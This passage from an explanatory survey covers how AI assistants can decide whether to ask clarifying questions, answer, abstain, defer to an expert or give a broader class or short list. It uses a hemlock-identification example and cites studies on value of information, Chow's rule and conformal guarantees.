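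These differences are small, and with Llama 3.1-8B a much simpler approach did nearly as well. Given an ordinary prompt to reason and then either ask or answer, the model asked 3.8 questions and scored 0.541, while REVOIR asked four and scored 0.544. REVOIR's lead was clearer with larger models, which asked very few questions when they could choose whether to ask.

### Answering first and being corrected

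Most stopping rules assume that the conversation ends with the assistant's answer. But people can reply "no, I meant the other one", and that correction may tell the assistant as much as a question would have. REVOIR includes this possibility in the value of answering now:

Value of answering now = expected quality of the answer + chance of a correction × (expected quality of the next answer − cost of the correction)

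The assistant estimates the chance that it will need correcting as 1 minus the probability of its leading interpretation. If it is 80% sure what the user means, it expects to need correcting one time in five.

When Nguyen-Hien and colleagues let simulated users correct the answers, REVOIR with Llama 3.1-8B needed only two to four questions and corrections in total, and its answers were about as good as before. The other methods needed more than they had when users could not make corrections. Entropy thresholding, which cannot take later corrections into account, reached 12.

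An assistant can sometimes save time by suggesting a likely fix before it has identified the fault. Suppose a washing machine won't start, and there is a 60% chance that somebody has switched on the child lock. Switching it off takes a minute and also tests the guess, because the machine still won't start if the cause is something else. Finding and reading out the error code, which would identify the cause, takes five minutes. If the assistant suggests the lock first and asks for the code only if that fails, the owner spends an average of 1 + 0.4 × 5 = 3 minutes. If it asks for the code first, the average is 5 + 0.6 × 1 = 5.6 minutes.

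The simulated users in the experiment knew what they had meant and rejected answers that didn't fit, but the gardener has no way to recognise a wrong answer. If the assistant says "cow parsley", she will probably believe it, and may not discover a mistake until somebody is ill. Answering first is a good substitute for asking only if the person will notice a mistake soon and can undo it easily.

### When the probabilities are wrong

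Both studies used programs to simulate users, and the methods estimated each question's value from the language model's own probabilities. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues compared their simulated user with human annotators, who agreed with it on whether to accept an answer in 72 of 89 cases. They also made the test harder by giving the assistant a different model of the user from the one that produced the replies. But a simulated user doesn't have to go and look for an answer, as a real person might, and the researchers call testing with real users an important next step.

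The probabilities are a more serious weakness. Dong and colleagues found that their models were reasonably calibrated on animals but less so on diseases, where mistakes matter more. They could check only the leading answer's probability, but the calculation also depends on the probabilities of the other answers.

An overconfident assistant may decide that no question is worth asking. Suppose that one plant in ten like the gardener's is hemlock, but the assistant puts the chance at 0.5%. It calculates that saying "harmless" has an expected loss of 0.5 and that question B would lower this to 0.3. That reduction of 0.2 is smaller than the loss of 0.5 from the trip needed to answer the question, so the assistant tells her at once that the plant is harmless. The real expected loss is 10. If it had asked, it would have given the right advice after either answer, because a report of blotches would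 have raised even its mistaken estimate to 8%, above the 4.8% boundary.

A confidence threshold would have failed here too, since it depends on the same probabilities. A designer could guard against the mistake by requiring the assistant to keep the probability of any dangerous class at or above a set minimum until the person has answered a question about that class.

### Controllers that learn to stop

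A learned controller does its calculations during training, so it can decide quickly during the conversation. Most of the research comes from *active feature acquisition*, the study of programs that choose which features of a case to pay for before predicting its class. The features are often medical tests, and the program gets its answers from stored records.

Aronsson and Chehreghani train a controller that, at every step, gives a probability to each remaining feature and to stopping. Training tries to minimise

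prediction loss + α × total cost of the features

where α sets how much cost matters. Because every training record is complete, the program can work out how good its prediction would have been if it had stopped after any step. It weights each of those losses by the probability of stopping there, adds the costs of continuing, and adjusts all the decisions in the sequence together.

A penalty of this kind lets the controller spend more on difficult cases and less on easy ones. With a fixed budget for each case, the controller has no reason to stop early if features are free up to the limit, because an ideal predictor never does worse with an extra feature. Aronsson and Chehreghani remove the option to stop when they train with a budget. They prove that, for the same average cost, the best controller with a penalty does at least as well as the best one with a budget.

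A controller trained with a cost penalty may learn to ask nothing at all. *The Lagrangian Structure of Cost-Penalized Active Feature Acquisition* (Bingham, 2026) compared methods on records from 202,971 hospital admissions, with 21 possible conditions and up to $30 to spend on tests for each patient. Seven of the nine established methods chose to stop with money left to spend in at least 87.5% of cases. Two of them never bought a test, and predicted the condition from how common each one was and the information available at the start.

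Bingham's explanation uses a rule that scores each test by its information gain minus a multiple of its cost. If every test scores zero or less at the start, the rule selects none. This is likely when one class is so common that there is little uncertainty to remove, or when there are many classes and each test does little to separate them. Suppose a designer sets the penalty for each question the gardener's assistant asks at 0.6 bits. Neither of its two questions provides that much information, so it would ask nothing and name cow parsley every time.

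The results fit this explanation but don't prove that it is why the seven methods failed. Bingham did not check whether the methods' learned scores were below zero, and notes that nobody had tuned the methods for these costs. The two methods that kept buying tests were the only ones trained with a fixed budget that penalised stopping early. A spending limit alone would not have helped, because it doesn't force the controller to buy anything.

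Tuning can make a large difference. For *AFABench*, a comparison of these methods on 11 datasets, Schütz, Wu and colleagues (2025) adjusted the penalty for each method and dataset until the methods requested a useful range of features. They left out combinations they could not tune this way reliably. A developer can detect a collapsed controller by counting how often it asks nothing. Overall accuracy may hide the collapse if one class is common.

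Even a controller that asks questions may stop at the wrong point if its penalty is in bits. Bingham also tested the rule on 12,000 intensive-care patients, 14% of whom died in hospital. The rule stopped after spending an average of $22 and predicted who would die with 86.9% accuracy. Buying every test cost $74 and raised accuracy only to 87.0%, but it raised macro-F1, a score that gives both outcomes equal weight however rare they are, from 0.63 to 0.67. The extra tests probably helped mostly with the patients who died. Whether they were worth the extra $52 depends on how bad it is to fail to predict a death, which a penalty in bits doesn't take into account.

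### Stopping too early

Dong's and Nguyen-Hien's methods and Bingham's rule all look only one question ahead, which Nguyen-Hien and colleagues list as a limitation of their work. For example, the questions to the boiler owner about the model and the number of flashes each have zero value alone, so the assistant stops before asking either. Bingham uses the same kind of case to prove that a one-step rule can stop while there is still something worth learning.

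A question can have zero value of information even when its answer would be informative. Suppose that calling hemlock harmless poisons somebody once in a hundred times instead of once in a thousand, so its loss is 1,000 instead of 100. The assistant may now say "harmless" only if the probability of hemlock is below 0.5%. A "no" about blotches lowers it only to 1.2%, and a "yes" about bracts only to 1.6%. Neither question alone can change the advice, so each has a value of zero, and the assistant tells the user to treat the plant as hazardous without asking anything.

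But if she reports both bracts and a stem without blotches, the probability of hemlock falls to 0.18%, and the assistant can tell her that the plant is harmless. Together, the two answers lower the expected loss from 4.5 to 3.575, a reduction of 0.925, which is more than the 0.5 that the trip adds. The mistake is a cautious one, since she treats a harmless plant as hazardous. But raising the stakes has made the assistant ask fewer questions, which is the opposite of what a designer would expect.

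A planner that looks further ahead can avoid this. Aronsson and Chehreghani write the general rule as a recursion, in which V₀ is the expected loss of stopping now and h is the number of questions the assistant can look ahead:

V_h = the smaller of V₀ and the lowest value, over all questions, of [question cost + expected V_{h−1} after the answer]

With h = 1, this is the one-step rule. With h = 2, the gardener's assistant would consider asking about the stem and then, after a "no", about the bracts. The trip adds 0.5 to the expected loss and the second look adds about 0.01, which brings the total to 4.08. This is less than 4.5, so the assistant would ask.

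More simply, the assistant can in this case treat "look at the stem and under the flowers" as a single question with four possible answers. The one-step rule alone then gives the saving of 0.925. This works well for features that somebody can check on the same trip, but the number of combinations grows quickly if the designer tries it with every set of questions.

Looking only one question ahead can also make an assistant ask too much. Schütz and colleagues built a dataset in which one feature indicates which group of other features is worth examining, but reveals nothing about the class. With five groups and no noise, they calculate that a program choosing features by information gain needs an average of 8.9 features to identify the class. The best possible program requests the guiding feature first and needs an average of 3.25. Of the four methods whose choices they plotted, only one learned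 to request the guiding feature consistently, and it did not always request it first.

It is less clear how often looking ahead matters outside invented examples. In Schütz and colleagues' comparison, it helped on several datasets, including a clinical trial and pictures of clothing. But one-step methods were often among the best, and the researchers concluded that planning further has little benefit on many real datasets. Controllers trained by trial and error should in principle have benefited most from planning, but they generally did worse than a simpler method that looked ahead, and the performance of some varied widely between training runs.

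Bingham generated 600 small random problems, each with four to six features at different prices, and found the best set of features for each by trying them all. The one-step rule found an equally good set in 97.3% of the problems. However, diagnostic guidelines often contain features that are useful only in combination, which random problems seldom do. A developer who knows of such a pair can have the assistant score the two questions together and use the one-step rule for the rest.

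## Withholding the answer or passing the case on

When no further question is worth asking, the assistant may still be too unsure to name the gardener's plant. It can then abstain or defer to somebody who can find out. The right choice depends on how bad a wrong name is compared with no name, and on what the gardener will do if she gets no name.

### Chow's rule

The standard rule for abstaining comes from Chow's *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970), a paper on pattern recognition. Suppose that a wrong name has a loss of 1, a right name has a loss of 0 and abstaining has a loss of d. If the most likely class has probability p, naming it has an expected loss of 1 − p. Abstaining is better when 1 − p is greater than d, which gives the rule:

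Abstain when p < 1 − d

From the gardener's description alone, cow parsley is the most likely species, with a probability of 0.6, so naming it has an expected loss of 0.4. If d is 0.3, so that three wrong names are as bad as ten unanswered requests, the boundary is 0.7 and the assistant should not name a species. If d is 0.5, it should say "cow parsley". With three candidates, the top probability is always at least one third, so an assistant with a d of two thirds or more would never abstain.

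The assistant doesn't need to know the exact probability to apply the rule, because an error in the estimate matters only if it moves the estimate across the boundary. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) gives the example of a d of 0.2, where probabilities of 0.88 and 0.96 lead to the same decision because both are above 0.8. *Multiple Reject Thresholds* reports that when estimates contain errors, a single boundary no longer gives the best trade-off between mistakes and abstentions, and separate boundaries for different classes can do better. An assistant that tends to be overconfident about cow parsley might need a probability of 0.8 before naming it, but only 0.7 before naming wild carrot.

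Chow's rule in this simple form treats every mistake as equally bad, so it has the same weakness as any single confidence threshold. If the gardener finds no bracts, for example, an assistant with a threshold of 0.7 would name cow parsley, which has a probability of 0.82, despite a 0.14 probability of hemlock.

### Errors among the cases answered

A stricter boundary usually makes the answers more accurate but leaves more people without an answer. Suppose the assistant has asked about the bracts. With a boundary of 0.7, it names a species whatever the gardener replies, and 16% of its answers are wrong. If the boundary is raised to 0.85, it names a species only after a "yes", when the probability of wild carrot is 0.89. The error rate among its answers falls to 11.5%, but coverage falls from 100% to 30.5%.

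In *On the Benefits of Uncertainty Estimation for Species Classification*, N'gadi, Laviale and colleagues (2026) measured this trade-off on diatoms, microscopic algae that scientists use to monitor freshwater quality. They trained an image classifier to distinguish 759 kinds and tested it on 7,090 photographs. When it had to name every specimen, it was right 95% of the time. Its macro-F1, which gives rare and common species equal weight, was 90.35%.

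The classifier was overconfident at first, with an average gap of 11.7 percentage points between its confidence and its accuracy. The researchers reduced the gap to 5.5 points by dividing its raw scores by 2.12 before turning them into probabilities, which lowers its confidence without changing which species it ranks first. They then had it name a specimen only if its confidence was at least 93.4%. It named 66.2% of the specimens, with a macro-F1 of 99.01%, and deferred the rest to a specialist.

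Most of the deferred specimens did not need a specialist. The classifier deferred about 2,400 specimens and made only about 355 mistakes on the whole test set. Even if all those mistakes were among the deferred specimens, the classifier would have named at least five in six of the deferred specimens correctly. A specialist would still have to look at them all, because nobody can tell in advance which ones the classifier got wrong.

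The deferrals were also uneven across species. The classifier always deferred on three species that each made up less than 0.3% of the training images, so it saved no work on them. A species with no accepted specimens also produces no automatic mistakes, so part of the rise in macro-F1 may come from difficult species dropping out of the calculation. A cautious plant assistant would likewise give most of its answers to people with common plants, and its average accuracy would not show this.

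### Guaranteeing an error rate

A developer may want to promise that no more than 10% of the assistant's answers will be wrong. Choosing a threshold that happened to give 10% errors on some test cases is not enough, because the result may have been lucky. Dong and Shinnou (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees*, allow for luck as follows:

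1. Run the model on held-out cases, which are cases with known answers that played no part in training it. Record an uncertainty score for each answer and whether the answer was right.
2. For each possible threshold, count how many answers it would accept and how many of those are wrong.
3. Calculate an upper limit on the true error rate, meaning the highest rate that is still plausible given those counts.
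4. Choose the threshold that accepts the most answers while keeping this upper limit at or below the target. If there is none, report that the target is unattainable.

The uncertainty score doesn't have to be a calibrated probability, as long as wrong answers tend to have higher scores than right ones. In one set of experiments, the score measured how much ten answers to the same question differed in meaning.

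The upper limit on the error rate is easiest to calculate when none of the accepted answers are wrong. After n correct answers in a row, the limit at 95% confidence is 1 − 0.05^(1/n), which first falls below 10% at n = 29. But an assistant with a true error rate of 5%, well within the target, has only a 23% chance of getting 29 in a row right. A larger sample allows for some mistakes, so a good assistant is more likely to pass.

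Priye, Wang and colleagues (2026) calculated in *Available Guardrails* that a developer needs 179 accepted answers to give an assistant with a 5% error rate an 80% chance of passing the 10% test. However, an overall guarantee could hide a much higher error rate for one kind of plant. For separate guarantees on 50 groups that all hold at once, the developer needs 450 accepted answers in each group, or 22,500 altogether. If the true error rate is 9%, each group needs 13,407. The diatom collection averages only 47 photographs per species, which would be too few to guarantee the error rate for every species.

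Whether a target error rate is attainable also depends on the model. On multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge, the strongest model Dong and Shinnou tested, Qwen2.5-14B (an older open model), was wrong 16.8% of the time when it answered everything. With a target of 10%, it answered 86.5% of the questions and got 9.2% of those wrong. With a target of 5%, it answered 66.1% and got 4.4% wrong. Vicuna-7B, which was wrong 41% of the time when it answered everything, missed the 5% target in all 100 random divisions of the questions into held-out and test sets.

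A threshold that only just passes is somewhat suspect. Another weak model, Vicuna-13B, passed the 5% test in 14 of 100 divisions, and its error rate on the test questions in those 14 averaged 5.5%. The guarantee limits how often the procedure approves a bad threshold across all attempts, including those in which it approves none. When approval is rare, lucky samples can therefore account for a large share of the approvals.

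### When the guarantee lapses

The guarantee requires the held-out cases and future cases to be *exchangeable*, meaning that only chance decided which came first. If an assistant was tested on plants from British gardens in June, this condition is not met when it is used in Canada, or in the same gardens in August.

Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026) show in *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* that a threshold that works on one collection of questions can fail on another. They had the model Qwen3-14B answer short factual questions and then estimate whether each answer was right. They calibrated the estimates on 500 questions from the TriviaQA collection and released only answers with an estimate above 0.65, which is Chow's rule with a d of 0.35. If the estimates had stayed calibrated, no more than 35% of the released answers would have been wrong. The actual share was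 23.0% on new TriviaQA questions but 63.2% on questions from another collection, NQ-Open, where the model would have done better by the researchers' scoring if it had abstained every time.

The automatic grading overstated both error rates because it rejected answers that did not exactly match the reference. When the researchers reviewed 150 replies, they found 40 correct ones that had been marked as mistakes. Their calibration also had no formal guarantee, but a threshold with such a guarantee would still depend on new cases resembling old ones, as theirs did.

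A guarantee can fail when the model changes, even if the questions stay the same. *Auditing Conformal Prediction for Language Models Under Inference-Time Model Shift* (2026) tested a related method that produces a set of possible answers meant to include the right one 90% of the time. On one collection of questions, the sets included the right answer 90.2% of the time when the researchers calibrated the method on the same model that they used. When they calibrated it on a different model, the average fell to 63.9%, and to 50.8% for the worst pairings. A developer who replaces the model behind a plant assistant therefore needs to set the assistant's threshold again.

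Abstaining more often may not help if the model is confident in its mistakes. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) tested models that interpret images of the Earth's surface under increasingly unfamiliar conditions. Withholding the least confident 10% of answers improved accuracy on ordinary images. As conditions became less familiar, the benefit disappeared, and withholding those answers lowered accuracy for the most overconfident models.

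A mismatch can also make a system needlessly cautious. In *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (2026), a threshold set on difficult questions made the system abstain on every easy one. A threshold set on easy questions let it answer them all with an error rate of 0.8%. Users would notice if an assistant never answered, but they may not notice if it made more mistakes, so the developer should keep checking a sample of its answers for errors.

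### Asking compared with deferring

Chow's rule assigns a single loss to abstaining, whatever happens next. *Learning with Rejection* mentions that this loss could represent further medical tests or passing a telephone caller from an automatic system to a person. For the gardener's assistant, these correspond to asking another question and deferring to a botanist. An assistant that has both options needs a separate loss for each.

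Suppose that a botanist's check always settles what the plant is and has a loss of 2. At six minutes per unit of loss, that equals 12 minutes for sending the photographs, waiting for a reply and taking up the botanist's time. If the assistant instead asks about purple blotches on the stem (question B), it may still make a mistake afterwards. The average loss from such mistakes is 1.225, and the assistant must add the loss from asking the question.

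| Action | Expected loss if the question costs 0.5 | Expected loss if the question costs 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Answer now ("treat as hazardous") | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| Defer to the botanist | 2 | 2 |
| Ask about the stem, then answer | 1.725 | 2.225 |

If the penalty for asking the question is 0.5, asking first is best. If it is 1, deferring is best, though asking is still much better than answering at once. Asking and deferring are equally good at 0.775. The earlier estimate of the penalty was 0.5 if the assistant also gave a provisional warning and 0.8 if it didn't, so leaving out that one-sentence warning would make deferring the better choice.

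The assistant should defer sooner when the stakes are higher. If calling hemlock harmless had a loss of 1,000 instead of 100, a "no" about the blotches would leave too much risk for the assistant to say "harmless", so it would have to send gardeners who gave that answer to the botanist anyway. Asking first would have a total expected loss of 2.455, compared with 2 for deferring immediately.

The botanist may also be wrong. If botanists called one hemlock in 50 harmless, deferring would have an expected loss of 2.2 at the original stakes. N'gadi and colleagues note that specialists can disagree about the same diatom, especially when the specimen is in poor condition. The developer should therefore estimate the expert's error rate as well as the assistant's.

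### How three models chose

Yang and Wu gave three language models the same choice between answering, asking and deferring, and the models did not all choose the same action in 137 of 200 cases. The 50 synthetic patients had 49 different conditions, and the models saw 25%, 50%, 75% or all of each patient's evidence without knowing how much was missing. A model that chose to ask saw a list of the unrevealed items and picked one. It received the answer from the patient's record and then had to diagnose or defer.

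The table gives the share of cases in which each model chose each action at the start.

| Model | Diagnose | Ask | Defer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 18.5% | 65.0% | 16.5% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 65.0% | 33.5% | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 53.5% | 21.0% | 25.5% |

In the most common disagreement, which occurred in 45 cases, Qwen asked for more evidence while the other two models made a diagnosis. Even when the models saw the complete records, at least two of them differed on 37 of the 50 cases. Qwen asked for more evidence in 50% of those cases, compared with 6% for Gemini and 2% for GPT, although there was none left to reveal. Some of the differences may come from the settings, because the researchers switched off GPT's reasoning but left the other two models on their defaults.

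To test whether Qwen asked for useful evidence, the researchers repeated each of its 105 answerable requests with an item drawn at random from the same list. Qwen made a diagnosis in 67.6% of cases with the item it had chosen and in 57.1% with the random one. This difference was just significant on one statistical test and just short of significance on another, so the researchers call it inconclusive. Of the diagnoses Qwen made, 64.8% were right with the chosen evidence and 66.7% with the random evidence. Choosing the evidence may have made Qwen more likely to make a diagnosis, but there is no sign that it made those diagnoses more reliable.

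In 24 of these pairs, the random item was the same as the chosen one. In the other 81, the chosen item led to a better result than the random item 16 times and a worse result 16 times. A right diagnosis counted as better than deferring, and deferring as better than a wrong diagnosis.

The researchers also tested whether Qwen did better with three actions than with a plain choice between diagnosing and abstaining.

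| Result in 200 cases | Diagnose or abstain | Diagnose, ask or defer |
|---|---|---|
| Right diagnosis | 105 | 78 |
| Wrong diagnosis | 32 | 30 |
| No diagnosis | 63 | 92 |

With three actions, 14 of the 32 wrong diagnoses became right ones or deferrals. But Qwen lost 43 of its 105 right diagnoses, and at least 12 of the 30 wrong diagnoses it now made were new. Under Chow's losses, the three-action version is better only if leaving a patient undiagnosed is less than 7% as bad as a wrong diagnosis, without counting any loss from asking.

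When all the evidence was available, having three actions looked safer because wrong diagnoses fell from nine to two in 50 cases. However, in 25 of those 50 cases, Qwen ended by asking for evidence that did not exist. The experiment also allowed only one question per case, which may have left Qwen without enough evidence when it needed several answers. The results are for one model on synthetic patients, but they suggest that a model can choose badly even when it has the right options.

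### A separate loss for each mistake

Instead of leaving the choice to the model, a developer can have the model estimate the probabilities and let ordinary code compare the losses. Derner (2026), in *CATWAY*, did this for robots that receive instructions in words. An instruction may be clear, ambiguous, impossible to carry out or unsafe, and the robot can execute it, ask about it or refuse. Most of the doubt is about the instruction, whereas the gardener's assistant is unsure about a plant, but the calculation is the same. Derner chose these losses:

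| Action | Clear | Ambiguous | Impossible | Unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Execute | 0 | 5 | 3 | 20 |
| Ask | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Refuse | 4 | 3 | 0 | 0 |

The system, called CATWAY, takes the action with the smallest expected loss. For example, if an instruction has a 90% chance of being clear and a 10% chance of being unsafe, executing it has an expected loss of 2.0, asking 1.1 and refusing 3.6. The robot should ask, although the instruction is very probably fine. Comparing the rows in general gives two boundaries:

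Execute when P(clear) > 5 × P(ambiguous) + 2 × P(impossible) + 18 × P(unsafe)

Refuse when 4 × P(impossible) + 5 × P(unsafe) > 3

In every other case, the robot asks. If the only doubt is whether an instruction is clear or unsafe, the robot executes it when the chance of it being clear exceeds 94.7% and refuses when the chance of it being unsafe exceeds 60%. An operator who thinks unsafe actions are worse than the 20 assigned to them can raise that number without retraining anything.

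CATWAY has a language model classify the instruction ten times and rate its ambiguity, impossibility and risk. A statistical model fitted to 432 labelled household instructions combines these answers into the probabilities. Derner tested the system without further adjustment on other household instructions, on two new kinds of robot (a factory arm and a delivery robot) and on TRUST-NAV, a set of smart-home instructions by other researchers. The tests used three small language models, each with and without reasoning. The table shows the average loss per instruction.

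| Method | Household | New robots | TRUST-NAV |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model chooses the action | 0.827 | 0.308 | 0.402 |
| Model chooses after reading the losses | 0.573 | 0.173 | 0.187 |
| One confidence threshold | 0.367 | 0.077 | 0.117 |
| CATWAY | 0.277 | 0.052 | 0.120 |

CATWAY executed none of the 142 unsafe instructions, but other cautious methods also executed none, and the model choosing for itself executed only one across all six set-ups. CATWAY's average loss was lower, but on household instructions it asked more often than the model choosing for itself (29% of cases against 23%) and executed fewer of the clear instructions (72% against 92%). It also needs 11 replies from the model for each decision, instead of one.

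In Derner's tests, the single confidence threshold, which is close to Chow's rule, did about as well as CATWAY outside the household set, with no significant difference between them on the new robots or on TRUST-NAV. Both methods learned from the same labelled instructions, so much of the advantage over simply asking the model may come from calibration rather than from the detailed losses.

The quality of the probabilities mattered a great deal. In one variation, Derner used only the ten votes, which were usually unanimous. Ten votes for "clear" cannot rule out the other conditions, so the method adds a small number, v, to each of the four counts. "Clear" has a weight of 10 + v, and each of the others has a weight of v. Under the first boundary, the robot executes only if 10 + v is greater than 25v, so v must be below about 0.42. In two of the six set-ups, the values of v that best fitted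 the household data were 0.45 and 0.56, so the robot never executed a clear instruction. In one of these set-ups, every unanimous vote for "clear" on the new robots was correct, but the robot asked an unnecessary question each time. Adding the ratings solved this problem.

No robot moved in these tests, and replies to the robot's questions followed a script. An AI assistant drafted many of the instructions, and one person checked the labels. Derner also chose the losses himself. When he changed them, CATWAY still did better than the methods in which the model chose the action, at least on the household instructions and the new robots.

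### When nobody is free to take the case

One objection to deferring is that it only moves the work to somebody else, who may be busy or may not exist. How serious this is depends on who handled such cases before. Specialists used to identify every diatom in a water sample, so a classifier that defers a third of them still saves most of the work. That saving matters because, as N'gadi and colleagues point out, there are fewer and fewer such specialists. The gardener had no botanist, so an assistant that sends her to one gives her more work.

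If she can't complete that task, the loss of 2 for deferring is too low. Suppose that half of the gardeners never reach a botanist and decide that the plant is probably harmless. Their expected loss is 10, so the average for deferring rises to 6, compared with 4.5 for telling everyone to treat the plant as hazardous. Deferring is worse than that advice if more than about three gardeners in ten fail to get an answer. If the assistant also says "Treat it as hazardous until somebody has checked it", and the gardeners follow this advice, the average falls to 3.25 even when half never reach a botanist. Asking about the stem still has a lower expected loss, at 1.725.

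Expert time can also run out. Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues (2026), in *To Defer or Not to Defer?*, studied a system that sends uncertain cases to a queue of human experts. A language model's answer goes straight to the user if the chance that it is right is high enough, and otherwise the case joins the queue. The boundary is:

Defer when P(answer is right) < 1 − (loss from deferring ÷ loss from a mistake)

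This is Chow's rule, except that d, the loss from deferring, changes from case to case. It includes the expert's time and the extra waiting that the case is expected to cause. A system that is 60% sure of its answer defers when experts are idle and d is 0.3, but answers without a check when the queue is long and d has risen to 0.6.

Total waiting time grows faster than the number of cases in the queue. If the experts finish at most one case per period, with a probability of μ, b queued cases wait an expected total of b × (b + 1) ÷ (2μ) periods. Ten cases wait a total of 55 ÷ μ periods and 20 cases wait 210 ÷ μ, nearly four times as long. In a test on medical multiple-choice questions, taking the queue into account was essential for keeping losses low when the experts could not keep up, but made no difference when they could finish each case before the next arrived.

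When the queue is full, Saketos and colleagues' system has to give its own answer, however unsure it is, because it has no other action. That would be a poor design for the gardener's assistant, because a shortage of botanists makes deferring less useful without making "cow parsley" any more likely to be right. The assistant could still tell her to treat the plant as hazardous, name a broader class or ask about the stem.

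Saketos and colleagues' system learns less when it defers fewer cases, because it gets feedback on an answer only when an expert checks the case. If it becomes too confident about one kind of case early on, it stops deferring those cases and gets no feedback to correct the error. Their method therefore uses a pessimistic estimate of accuracy for any confidence level that experts have not yet checked often, and defers more of those cases until it has enough results. This takes more expert time at the start, and the mathematics assumes that the experts are always right.

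Yang and Wu warn that unnecessary deferrals in medicine can delay care and add to clinicians' workload. An assistant can reduce the work by sending the expert what it has already collected. If the botanist receives the gardener's photographs and answers, along with the remaining candidates, the gardener won't have to answer the same questions again. The assistant should also tell the gardener when to expect a reply and what to do with the plant in the meantime.

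## Giving a broader class, a short list or a statement of doubt

While the gardener waits for the botanist, the assistant can tell her part of what it knows. It could name a group her plant almost certainly belongs to, list the species it might be, or name the most likely one and say how sure it is. Any of these can be more useful than no answer, but a careless version may leave out hemlock, the one candidate that could hurt her.

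### Climbing a hierarchy

Biologists group species into genera and genera into families. If a species identification is correct, so are the genus and family it implies. The probability of a genus is the sum of the probabilities of its species.

Suppose somebody sends a photograph of a thistle, and the model assigns a probability of 0.55 to spear thistle, 0.38 to creeping thistle and 0.07 to musk thistle. Spear thistle and creeping thistle both belong to the genus *Cirsium*, so the probability of *Cirsium* is 0.93. Musk thistle belongs to a different genus, *Carduus*. If the threshold for answering is 0.9, an assistant that can only name species would have to abstain, but one that can use broader names could say that the plant is a *Cirsium* thistle.

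Goren, Galil and El-Yaniv (2024), in *Hierarchical Selective Classification*, call this rule Climbing. It works as follows:

1. Adjust the model's probabilities so that they are better calibrated.
2. Start at the most likely species.
3. If its probability is below the threshold, move up to the group that contains it and add up the probabilities of all the species in that group.
4. Repeat until a group reaches the threshold, then give that group as the answer.

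If the threshold for the thistle were 0.95, the climb would continue past *Cirsium* to the daisy family.

Another rule chooses the most specific group anywhere in the tree that reaches the threshold, even if it doesn't contain the most likely species. Suppose species A has a probability of 0.4 and is alone in its genus, while B and C share a genus and have 0.3 each. With a threshold of 0.4, the rule gives A. With a threshold of 0.6, it gives the genus of B and C. If the plant is A, the higher, more cautious threshold has replaced a right answer with a wrong one. Climbing can't cause this error, because every group it reaches contains A.

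Goren and colleagues compared the rules on 1,115 image classifiers trained on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. They used a combined measure of how many mistakes a classifier makes at each level of detail. Compared with naming a class or abstaining, Climbing improved this measure by an average of 15% and the other rule by 7%. On six classifiers trained on wildlife photographs from iNaturalist, the improvements were 24% and 10%.

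### Accuracy against detail

An assistant could always be right by answering "a plant", so a test of broader answers also has to measure how much detail they give. Goren and colleagues do this by extending the idea of coverage to partial answers:

Coverage of an answer = 1 − log(classes in the group) ÷ log(classes altogether)

With 1,000 classes, a single class has a coverage of 1, a group of 10 has 0.67, a group of 100 has 0.33 and the whole collection has 0. If the tree has no groups between the single classes and the whole collection, the average of these values across answers is the ordinary coverage.

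The table shows the average coverage of the 1,115 classifiers when the researchers set the threshold for a particular accuracy. The last column converts each average into the size of a group with the same coverage.

| Target accuracy | Average coverage | Equivalent group size, out of 1,000 classes |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.87 | 2 or 3 |
| 95% | 0.76 | 5 |
| 99% | 0.40 | 63 |
| 99.5% | 0.26 | 166 |

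Reducing the error rate from 10% to 5% removes little detail, but reducing it from 5% to 1% removes a lot. The classifier probably makes the last few mistakes with high confidence, so catching them requires a threshold so high that many correct answers also become vaguer.

To choose the threshold, Goren and colleagues find, for each held-out picture, the lowest threshold at which Climbing gives a right answer, and then sort these thresholds. With 99 pictures and a target accuracy of 90%, they would use the 90th lowest. They used 5,000 pictures, and for targets of 90% and above the average accuracy came within 0.02 percentage points of the target. As with the guarantees in the last section, this works only if new pictures resemble the held-out ones.

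### Choosing groups that help with the decision

Giving a broader class helps the gardener less. Her three candidates belong to three different genera, so the genus of cow parsley has the same probability as cow parsley itself, 0.6. Naming the carrot family is certain to be right in this example, but the family includes carrots, parsley and dill as well as hemlock, so she still doesn't know whether to keep away from the plant.

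Goren and colleagues give an example in which a broader answer is much more useful. A classifier examining a brain scan gives a probability of 0.33 to each of three kinds of malignant tumour. It can't name the kind, but it can report with 99% confidence that the tumour is malignant, so doctors can act immediately. Unlike botanical families, which reflect ancestry, the groups in this example reflect how urgently a patient needs treatment.

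The plant assistant has to compare the losses first and use the hierarchy only to decide how specific a name to give. If a developer gave it a second tree, with cow parsley and wild carrot under "harmless" and hemlock under "hazardous", "harmless" would have a probability of 0.9. An assistant with a threshold of 0.9 would stop there, as one with a single confidence threshold would. Under the losses used so far, it should instead treat the plant as hazardous whenever the probability of hemlock is above about 5%. Climbing the tree can't apply that boundary, because it starts from the most likely species and never considers hemlock separately.

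### Short lists with a guarantee

A short list can be more precise than a broader class because it can combine any species, whether or not they are closely related. *Conformal prediction* is a method for making lists that contain the right class at least a chosen share of the time, such as 90%. A common version works like this:

1. Take held-out cases with known answers, such as 99 plants.
2. Give each plant a score, which is 1 minus the probability that the model gave to the true species. A high score means that the model thought the truth unlikely.
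3. Sort the scores and take the 90th smallest. Suppose that it is 0.75.
4. For a new plant, list every species with a probability of at least 1 − 0.75 = 0.25.

If the new plant is exchangeable with the held-out ones, its score is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined order. So the score has at least a 90% chance of falling within the first 90, and whenever it does, the true species is on the list.

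This guarantee holds even if the model's probabilities are poorly calibrated. But if the model often gives the true species a low probability, the cut-off falls and the lists get longer. Most people would easily understand "cow parsley or wild carrot" but struggle to use a list of 14 species from six genera. Goren and colleagues argue that named groups are easier to interpret than arbitrary sets.

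Some plant apps already switch between a single name and a list, though without this guarantee. *Evaluating species identification apps as a tool for small plot-based surveys* (Wanigasinghe, Haughland and colleagues, 2026) describes the rule in Flora Incognita, a free app. The app gives no name if its best suggestion scores below 0.2, and more than one name if the score is between 0.2 and 0.7.

The researchers tested the app on 5,291 photographs of 119 species from small plots in Alberta. After they excluded the 209 photographs that scored below 0.2, the app's first suggestion was right 79.2% of the time. They put the accuracy of expert surveys at 90% to 95%.

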